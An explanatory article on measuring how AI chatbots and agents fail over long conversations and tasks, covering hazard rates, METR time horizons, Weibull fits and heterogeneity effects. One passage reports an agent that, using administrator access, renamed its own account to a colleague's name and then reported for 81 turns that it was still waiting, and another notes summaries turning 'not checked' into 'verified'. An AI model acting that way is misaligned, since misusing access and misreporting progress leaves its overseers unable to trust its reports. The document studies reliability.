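# Constant and history-dependent failure rates in long AI conversations and agent runs

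## What do "memoryless" and "path-dependent" mean for a failure rate?

An AI model's failure rate in a long conversation or automated task is the chance that it goes wrong at each successive point. The rate is memoryless if that chance stays the same throughout, whatever has come before, just as a die is no more likely to show a six on the hundredth throw than on the first. It is path-dependent if the chance depends on what has built up so far, such as an uncorrected mistake or a manner of speaking the model has slipped into. The distinction matters mostly when using a short test to predict a long run. A tester can measure a memoryless rate over the first few exchanges and calculate the risk over a hundred, but the same calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten if the rate is path-dependent.

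A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and adding it to that text. A chatbot is an LLM that exchanges messages with a user. An agent is an LLM that also acts, for instance by running code or editing files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls its tools and tracks its progress.

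A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *step* is one action by an agent, such as a tool call, and its result. A *run* is one complete conversation or agent attempt. The *context* is all the text the model receives before producing its next output, which in a chat is normally every message so far. Researchers count turns and steps in different ways. For example, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) let a single turn contain many steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

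Counting failures also requires a definition of failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish an error, which is a deviation in the state of the run, from a failure, which is a breach of the task's requirements. An agent that misreads a delivery date has made an error, but it fails only if the order goes out wrong, and it may notice and correct the mistake before then. A run can therefore become riskier well before it fails.

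### Hazard and survival

The vocabulary for all this comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live and how long machine parts last. Let T be the turn at which a run first fails. The hazard at turn t is the chance of failing at that turn, given no failure so far:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

Survival is the chance of having had no failure up to and including turn t. A run survives to turn t only by getting past each turn in order, so survival is a product:

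S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose 1,000 conversations begin, 20 fail at the first turn, and 49 of the remaining 980 fail at the second. The hazard is 2% at turn 1 and 5% at turn 2, where the 20 that have already failed are no longer counted as at risk. The probability of surviving both turns is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, which matches the 931 conversations left. This product formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any pattern of failure, even if the turns are not independent, provided each hazard is calculated among the runs still going.

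Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, put chatbot conversations into this form. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, followed each with up to eight messages meant to make it change its answer (by appealing to expert opinion, for example, or by being rude), and counted the first wrong answer as the failure. If the answer was still correct after the eighth message, we know only that T is greater than 8. Statisticians call such a conversation censored, because observation ended before any failure occurred. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warn that discarding censored cases can bias the predictions. Calculating the failure rate turn by turn avoids this problem, because a censored conversation counts among those at risk in every turn observed.

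### Constant, turn-dependent and state-dependent hazards

The simplest possibility is a constant hazard: h(t) = p at every turn of every run. Each factor in the product is then the same, and

S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how long a run can be while keeping a chance s of getting through without a failure, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(s), and so

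n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this horizon formula, writing it in terms of accuracy per step (1 − p). They state that it assumes constant accuracy, independent steps, and a model that never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail. With a hazard of 1% per step, as Wang and colleagues note, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. With a hazard of 0.1%, it does so at 693 steps. Small improvements in an already reliable model therefore greatly increase the number of steps it can complete without error.

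Requiring a higher chance of success also reduces the number of steps a run can have. At a 1% failure rate per step, an 80% chance of success allows about 22 steps, and a 99% chance allows one. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that under a constant hazard the ratio between two such horizons does not depend on the failure rate p, so the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Ord measures length by the time a human would need for the task, so his hazard is a rate per minute of human work rather than a probability per step, but the same arithmetic applies.

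What makes the constant hazard memoryless is the following short calculation. Take a run that has already survived m turns. The chance that it survives n more is S(m + n) divided by S(m):

(1 − p)^(m + n) / (1 − p)^m = (1 − p)ⁿ

Because m cancels out, a conversation with 500 clean turns behind it is as likely to last any given number of further turns without a failure as one that has just begun. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, where an atom's half-life is its median remaining life from any starting moment. He remarks that this property would be surprising in a system that reasons.

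If the tester does not know p, a long clean record is still informative, because 500 turns without a failure make it likely that p is small. But the record doesn't show whether this conversation, at this point, is more or less likely to fail next than any other. 500 clean turns in a single conversation are therefore the same evidence as 500 clean opening turns in separate conversations. This equivalence makes short tests attractive, but it holds only while the hazard is constant.

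A hazard can also change with the turn number and with nothing else. Think of a scripted interview whose eighth question is the hardest: the risk jumps at turn 8, but it jumps equally for every run that gets there, however the first seven turns went. A model in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how this looks in a formula. The event of interest there is an agent's first "claim", an act that ends its episode, and runs that have made no claim by step 20 are censored. The equation is

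logit(h(t)) = α(t) + Xβ

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, and X holds the conditions that the experimenters set. The baseline can rise or fall freely from one step to the next, yet no term in the equation records what the agent did earlier in the run. Under a turn-dependent hazard, first turns are a poor guide to late ones, so a tester has to observe the late turns too. Still, the tester has no need to know what happened on the way. Such a hazard is neither memoryless, since it changes, nor path-dependent.

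With a state-dependent hazard, which is path-dependence in the strict sense, two runs at turn 30 can face quite different risks because of what has happened in each. Li and colleagues allow for this by conditioning the hazard on the dialogue up to that turn, which they summarise in a few measurements, including how much the latest user message differs in meaning from the one before it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the path-level hazard, which applies to one particular history, from the marginal hazard, which is the average over all histories that have survived to a given step. An evaluator who reports the percentage of runs that failed at turn 30 is reporting the marginal hazard.

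The averaging hides differences between runs. A marginal hazard that rises with turn number could mean that every run is growing riskier at the same pace, or that a few runs have gone badly wrong while the rest are as sound as ever. Fixed differences between easy and hard cases also make the marginal hazard harder to interpret, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* for one widely used kind of reliability curve. Separating turn-dependence from state-dependence requires holding the turn number fixed and varying the history. Sinha and colleagues did this by replacing a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measuring accuracy at the same later turn. The length of the conversation is enough to explain any drop in accuracy that occurs with an error-free history, but if accuracy drops further as the share of mistakes rises,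 the content of the history also affects it.

### What carries the past forward

An LLM's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed during a conversation, so earlier turns can affect it only through the text in its context. Turn 3 can influence turn 30 only if its words are still in the context at turn 30, or if they shaped other words that are.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a theorem in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. A Markov chain is a process that moves at random among a set of states, where the odds of the next move depend on the present state and not on how the process got there. Zekri and colleagues prove that any model that generates text token by token, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the most tokens it can take in at once), is equivalent to a Markov chain whose state is the entire content of the context.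 Each new token is added to the end of the text, which moves the chain to a new state. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops off the front. A toy model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, and they could extract its complete 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they estimate that the table has about 10 to the power 9,632 non-zero entries.

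*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes the same point. If each token is a state, the process has a long memory, because the next token may depend on all of the last K tokens, where K is the window size. If the whole window is one state, the next token depends only on the current state, although the model behaves the same way under both descriptions.

So a process can depend on its past and still be memoryless given its full current state, because "memoryless" has two senses. A constant hazard means that the past is irrelevant, whereas the Markov property means only that the past adds no information once the full current state is known. An LLM's current state includes the transcript, so a transcript with an uncorrected mistake and one without are different states, and the theorem allows them to have very different hazards. It requires two runs to have the same hazard only when their contexts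 match token for token.

Because earlier turns affect the model only through the context, a tester who wants to study turn 100 does not need to hold a conversation for 99 turns first. She can write or copy the earlier turns and give them to the model as a prefilled history, which produces the same output probabilities as a live conversation with the same text. This lets her test how the model behaves in a given state, but it doesn't measure how often runs reach that state, and the text may not resemble what a real conversation would have produced.

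In agent runs, earlier errors can persist in more places. Wang and colleagues list the context, plans, summaries and stored memories; the files, databases and outside services that the agent has touched; and, where several agents work together, their shared messages. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For its remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The mistaken belief that it had asked Alex stayed in the context, and every later step relied on it. The account name had also changed in the chat system, and restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have changed it back.

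An agent's full current state includes part of the outside world, so a test that reproduces only the transcript may restart the agent from a state it was never in. The agent's own record can also become inaccurate. Wang and colleagues observe that when a harness condenses a long context into a summary, the summary can change "not checked" to "verified" without leaving any sign of the change.

These states are too large to tabulate, so analysts work with coarser ones. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, group the steps of recorded agent runs into a few types, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and count how often each type leads to each other type, to success or to failure. Coarse states can lose the Markov property even when the full ones have it. For example, two agents may both be "planning", one from sound notes and the other from corrupted ones. Tran-Truong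 and Le therefore check for the property by testing whether knowing the step before the current one improves the prediction of what comes next, and whether the transition pattern drifts as runs go on. They say the fitted chain is not meant to recover every hidden state of the agent. They have so far validated the method on seven controlled collections of traces and left raw runs from public agent benchmarks for later, so it is still largely unknown how well a few states can summarise real agent work.

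### An example with two states

Even two states are enough to show how far a short test can mislead. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that a conversation is always in either a clean state or a degraded state, and that it begins clean. In the clean state the hazard is 0.05% per turn, one failure in 2,000. In the degraded state it is 5%, one in 20. After each clean turn that it survives, the conversation has a 1% chance of slipping into the degraded state, where it then stays for good. (Wang and colleagues use a similar scheme of clean, contaminated and failed runs, but give contaminated runs a chance of recovery.)

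At turn 1 every conversation is clean and the hazard is 0.05%. By turn 2, one in a hundred of the survivors has slipped, and the overall hazard is 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.1%. It has doubled after a single turn, though 99% of conversations are exactly as safe as they were. To go further, write C(t) for the chance that a conversation reaches turn t unfailed and clean, and D(t) for the chance that it reaches turn t unfailed and degraded. Then

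C(t + 1) = 0.9995 × 0.99 × C(t)

D(t + 1) = 0.95 × D(t) + 0.9995 × 0.01 × C(t)

and survival through turn t is C(t + 1) + D(t + 1). The last column of the table shows what a tester would predict from the first-turn hazard alone, on the assumption that it stays constant.

| Turn | Degraded share of runs still going | Overall hazard at this turn | Failed by the end of this turn | Predicted from the first turn |
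|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0.41% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 0.64% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 17.9% | 0.94% | 28.0% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 1.04% | 56.5% | 4.9% |

The tester could measure the first-turn failure rate perfectly, on millions of conversations, and still expect about one in twenty conversations to fail by turn 100, when more than half actually do. Testing more first turns would not help, because the extra failures come from a state that no conversation is in at turn 1.

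The third column can also mislead. The overall hazard climbs quickly at first, then flattens out near 1.05% because failure keeps removing degraded conversations. If no conversation ever ended, about 63% would be degraded by turn 100, but among those still going the share is about 20%, and it hardly rises after that. Each turn, newly degraded conversations raise that share about as much as failures lower it. From then on, the number of surviving conversations shrinks at the rate at which conversations leave the clean state, which is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.99, or 1.05% per turn.

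Between turns 80 and 100, four in five of these conversations have a hazard of 0.05% per turn, the same as on the day's first message, and the remaining fifth have a hazard a hundred times higher. The average hazard moves only from 1.02% to 1.04%, which no realistic sample could distinguish from a constant. Someone who looked only at these turns would naturally conclude that the conversations fail in a memoryless way at about 1% per turn, though none of them has a hazard of 1%. If a tester could tell from the transcript which state a conversation was in, neither the rest of its history nor the turn number would help predict whether the next turn fails.

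## Do agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

The best-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail assumes a constant failure rate. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token at a time become unreliable as their answers get longer. His argument assumes that each token has the same chance e of making the answer wrong, and that the model can't correct the error later. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, the model gets a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer right less than 1% of the time.

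The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Permanence is plainly too strong an assumption, because a model that makes a mistake in a calculation can notice it a few lines later and redo the work. The argument also leaves e unspecified, and e determines whether failure becomes likely at a thousand tokens or at ten million. Testing the idea required measuring how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and usable data came in 2025 from tests of agents.

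### METR's time horizons

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared METR's AI agents with human professionals on 170 tasks, most of them in software. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, 66 of these are single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research tasks that take at least eight hours.

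The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs for it. METR pays professionals to attempt the task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same task several times (six, in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each final result as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

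ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The agent's ability enters through α, and β gives the amount by which each doubling of the task length lowers the log odds. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which this curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it passes through 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, these were 59 minutes and 15 minutes.

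A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people. On the page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Ord's half-life

Ord took METR's published results for six agents and drew a different curve through them, the one that a constant hazard would produce. With λ as the hazard per minute of human work, the curve is

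S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p, and then to another rate q, gives the ratio between their horizons:

t(p) / t(q) = ln(p) / ln(q)

At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 99% horizon is 0.01005 / 0.693 times the 50% horizon, or 1/69, which Ord rounds to 1/70. Each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

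Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, whereas the formula predicts a third. Ord judged that close enough, given the noise. He found that the exponential curve fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse. Overall, it fitted about as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical test of this comparison, but listed one as future work. He argued mainly from simplicity, treating a constant hazard as a sensible default until somebody found a systematic departure from it.

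Ord also suggested a mechanism. If a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task, then the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the chain. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two, since a 50% chance of completing each day's work gives only a 25% chance of completing both. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Under this model, if horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they had since 2019, agents would do tasks of any given length at 99% reliability about four years after first doing them at 50%.

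One curve in METR's data, the one for humans, did not fit a constant hazard. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also noted that the curve pools people of different ability, which could explain the result.

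### Adding a second parameter

Hamilton (2026) ran the kind of analysis that Ord had asked for, using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis that contains the constant hazard as a special case. Its survival and hazard functions are

S(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

h(t) = kλ(λt)^(k − 1)

The new number k determines how the hazard changes with t. When k = 1, the second formula reduces to h(t) = λ, a constant. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with t, as it does for a car part that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls. At k = 0.6, the hazard is proportional to t^(−0.4), so each tenfold increase in t cuts it by 60%.

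Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for the humans. Newer models had much lower values of λ, the overall level of the hazard, but k showed no clear trend with size or ability. Hamilton warns that k and λ are correlated and that there is little data, especially for weak models that fail nearly every task.

The same steps as before give the ratio between two horizons. Setting S(t) = p gives (λt)ᵏ = −ln(p), so t(p) = (−ln p)^(1/k) / λ, and

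t(p) / t(q) = (ln p / ln q)^(1/k)

This is Ord's ratio raised to the power 1/k. When k is below 1, the exponent is greater than 1, so it makes a small fraction much smaller. The table shows some consequences, including the predicted success rate on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon.

| Shape k | 80% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
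|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 1/3.1 | 1/69 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/110 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 1/21 | 1/93,000 | 20% |

A lower k raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With k at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the formula gives people a 22% chance of success on a 12-hour task, which agrees with the human results that had puzzled Ord. The same formula puts their 99% horizon at about 0.06 seconds, which is not credible because it extrapolates the curve far beyond the tasks it was fitted to. The 99% horizons of AI agents come from the same kind of extrapolation.

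Within two weeks of Hamilton's post, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a distribution with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as its special case. The low k values are good evidence that METR's curves are not exponential, but weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The models all attempted largely the same tasks, so a peculiarity of the task suite would push every k in the same direction.

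Ord says the values of k cluster around 0.6, while Hamilton gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models. The table shows that this difference has a large effect. An agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of nearly three minutes if k is 0.9, but about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord's four-year wait for 99% reliability becomes about six years at k = 0.6, if horizons keep doubling every seven months.

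Hamilton's main comparison was between the Weibull and METR's own logistic curve, and it came out close to a draw. Each fitted better for seven language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The draw does little to rescue the constant hazard, because METR's curve implies a falling hazard too, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An 80% horizon of one quarter of the 50% horizon, T, makes METR's formula almost exactly

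S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

As a survival curve, this has a hazard rate of 1/(T + t), which halves between t = 0 and t = T.

The Weibull curve and METR's curve nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80% but separate outside that range. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

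### How far the data reach

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how large the uncertainty is. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 1/11 of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it about 1/3. As an illustration, three ways of calculating a 99% horizon from these figures give very different results. A constant hazard that matches the 50% horizon gives about four minutes. METR's logistic formula, fitted to both horizons, gives seven seconds, and a Weibull curve fitted to both gives two and a half seconds.

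Even the starting estimates are uncertain. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, gives the 4 hours 49 minutes a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is even less certain because METR reads it off the same fitted curve. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and shorten the 80% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons therefore only restates the curve's slope and can't be used as an independent check on its shape.

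Opus 4.5 shows how easily the ratio can change. Ord had expected the model's wide gap between the two horizons to mean a low, human-like k, and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave an ordinary one. METR had meanwhile enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new suite as about 4.9 hours, and Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, has quoted an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what he took to be the same model. The ratio of those figures is 1/7, close to the 1/6.6 that k = 0.6 implies, so the change of tasks may explain much of what puzzled Ord. METR (2026) reports that the same enlargement raised the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%.

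Kwa quoted the 42 minutes in reply to a critical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, whose argument depends on what an 80% horizon means. It can mean the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already comes close to the second definition because METR fits it to hard and easy tasks together. Barry's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Analysts working from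 largely the same results thus disagree by more than a factor of ten about the 80% horizon, even without extrapolating to 99%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many very short tasks, and METR estimates it would need around 300 diverse tasks for each band of task length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If bugs made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

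The suite has few long tasks, and the longest take about 30 hours. Professionals have rarely been timed completing these. Barry estimated that something like five of the 30 longest tasks have measured times and that experts guessed the rest, and Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of times across the whole suite come from experts' estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved so many of the hard tasks that METR could hardly set an upper bound on its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The writer Ramez Naam puts that model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

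METR replaced these results with new measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The longer tasks should help set upper bounds on the strongest models' time horizons, but they don't help measure the 99% horizon, which depends on many short tasks.

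### Long tasks are not the later parts of short ones

Even a perfect fit to plentiful data, with k at exactly 0.6, would not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The t in these formulas is the length of the task, so the curve compares tasks of different lengths. METR scores the final result of each run and does not record when the run went wrong. An agent that deletes the project's files with its first command and one that botches the last edit both count as one failure on an eight-hour task.

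Reading such a curve as survival along a run assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task. If that assumption is wrong, the curve can mislead. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it gets through the first hour 70% of the time and, when it does, gets through the second hour 50% of the time. It therefore succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard would have predicted 25%, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 35%. An analyst with only the final results would report a falling hazard, even though the agent's chance of failing rose from 30% in the first hour of each two-hour run to 50% in the second.

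This case only requires long tasks to be easier per minute than short ones, which is quite possible. For example, the agent has to understand the instructions for every task, and that doesn't necessarily get harder as tasks get longer. Long tasks may also contain more repetition, or more ways around an obstacle. Fixed differences in difficulty between tasks can bend the curve in the same direction, even if each task has a constant failure rate.

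Nguyen and Fithian's results make the survival interpretation hard to defend for METR's suite in particular. They estimated how difficulty changes with human time from the successes and failures of 26 models, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for an AI agent than a two-minute one. If the curve measured survival, agents would have almost no risk of failing between the second minute and the thirtieth, and then the risk would return. A far more natural explanation is that the suite's half-hour tasks happen to be easy for their length. Since every model faces the same flat stretch, it could also affect every estimate of k at once.

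When an agent repeats a task, its attempts often all succeed or all fail. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run independently had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only one time in 32. Nguyen and Fithian find the pattern throughout the data. All runs had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, while METR's type of model would predict about 60% if runs were independent. So an agent's 50% success rate at a given length describes a mixture of tasks it can nearly always do, tasks it can almost never do, and some in between. The rate gives little information about when during a run the agent fails.

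METR's rules for what counts as a task also mean that its suite can't directly test Ord's picture of a long task as a chain of shorter ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. It wants long tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. Nobody can build such a task by joining short ones together, so the suite contains no pairs in which the longer task is simply the shorter one done twice.

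Figures from outside METR's suite show the same shallow decline with length and are as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the rate on the longer tasks would have been 21%. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have given 5% on the longer tasks. Both months correspond to a k a little below 0.5.

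But the success rate in OpenAI's data also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If monitoring tasks tend to be long, a larger share of them among the longer tasks would be enough to keep the success rate up. The horizons themselves are also much shorter than METR's. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, compared with the four hours he reads from METR's chart for Mythos Preview.

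There is therefore good evidence that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard per human minute predicts. But this finding is about collections of tasks, so it leaves open whether the hazard within a run falls, stays level or rises. Finding out requires scoring each turn or step during the run, and in experiments that do this, accuracy per step can fall as the run goes on.

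## What do turn-by-turn failure rates show, and what can they hide?

Scoring every turn shows when each run first failed, which METR's final scores do not record, and lets an evaluator estimate the hazard at each turn. But the estimate describes the runs as a group, and the runs that reach turn 20 are not a fair sample of those that began. If the hazard changes from one turn to the next, individual runs may have become more or less likely to fail, or only the mix of runs still going may have changed.

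### A waiting game

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or hold out for two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run with a reward of 1, while waiting to the end earned 2. They ran the game 84,540 times, testing each of eight models under 64 conditions. Some agents could see what others in the room had done, and some had to question themselves with a tool before answering. Many also had a persona, such as a child who craved marshmallows or an adult who felt neutral about them.

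Averaged over the conditions, 6.2% of runs ended at the first step, and 17.6% had ended by the last. The chance that a surviving run would end therefore fell to an average of about 0.7% at each of the other 19 steps. Agents may have become less likely to eat the longer they waited, but the same numbers would appear if some agents were always likely to eat, and mostly did so at the first step, while the rest were never likely to.

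### How constant hazards add up to a falling one

Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 1% per turn and the other half a constant 10%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 5 from the safer half and 50 from the riskier half fail at turn 1, so the overall hazard is 5.5%. That leaves 495 safer conversations and 450 riskier ones. The riskier ones are now 47.6% of those remaining, so the overall hazard at turn 2 drops to 5.3%.

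| Turn | Conversations still going | Share with a 10% hazard | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 808 | 41% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 650 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 481 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 308 | 1% | 1.1% |

No conversation became any safer. Statisticians call fixed differences like these heterogeneity. The size of the drop follows from a short calculation. Let m be the average hazard among the conversations still going, and v the variance of their hazards. A conversation with hazard h gets through the turn with probability 1 − h, so it counts towards the next turn's average with that weight. The next overall hazard is therefore the average of h(1 − h) divided by the average of 1 − h, which simplifies to

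m − v / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.055 and v is 0.045², or about 0.002, so the hazard falls by 0.21 percentage points from the first turn to the second. Because a variance is never negative, mixing conversations with constant hazards can't make the overall hazard rise. The overall hazard stays level only if every conversation has the same hazard.

Proschan (2000) found the same effect in air-conditioning failures across a fleet of jet airplanes, in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper. The pooled data seemed to show a failure rate that fell over time. When he analysed each airplane separately, its failures fitted a constant rate, and the rates differed between airplanes. Ord points out that METR's tasks could behave the same way.

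Heterogeneity makes a short test overestimate failures in long conversations, whereas the degraded state in the earlier two-state example made it underestimate them. A tester who measured the 5.5% failure rate at the first turn in this example and assumed it stayed constant would expect 94% of conversations to fail within 50 turns, but only 69% do.

The overall hazard can fall even while every conversation's hazard is rising. If each conversation's hazard in the same two halves grows by 3% of its current value every turn, by turn 20 it is 75% higher than at the start. The overall hazard still falls from 5.5% to 3.0%, because the riskier conversations now fail even sooner.

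### What the waiting game can show

Differences fixed before the first step explain much of the early spike in the marshmallow game. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate that the odds of eating at any given step were 8.65 times higher for agents playing a child, and 5.6 times higher for agents playing a senior, than for agents playing an adult. When they removed the personas, the spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. The models also differed widely. Of the 13,780 early endings the researchers could classify by stated motive, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 4,545 and GPT-4o mini produced 15.

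It is also unclear what counts as a failure in the persona results. The game's rules allow an agent to eat at any time, and an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions well when it eats one immediately.

The effect of runs dropping out is easiest to see in the share of companions each agent had seen eat. For any one agent, this share can only grow as the game goes on, yet the average among agents still waiting sometimes fell. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that agents who had seen many others eat were more likely to eat, which left behind those who had seen fewer. Agents may have copied each other, although those who could see their companions had almost the same hazard overall as those who were alone. Agents in the same room may also have shared a persona that made all of them likely to eat.

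For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard rose a second time from about step 14. A mixture of constant hazards can't produce a rising hazard, so the risk of eating must have gone up in at least some runs. The game can't show why, because every message states how many minutes have passed, and the agents may have responded to that count or to the growing record of their own replies.

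The agents' stated reasons don't settle the matter. Agents cited craving or impulse in 43% of early endings but only 16% of late ones, while fatigue rose to 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these explanations as text rather than evidence of what caused the decision, and suggest that the models have learned how people write about waiting. Part of the shift may also come from a change in which agents were still waiting. More than half of the agents that ate while playing a child cited impulse, so if those agents mostly ate early, fewer were left to cite it later.

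### Objections to a correct answer

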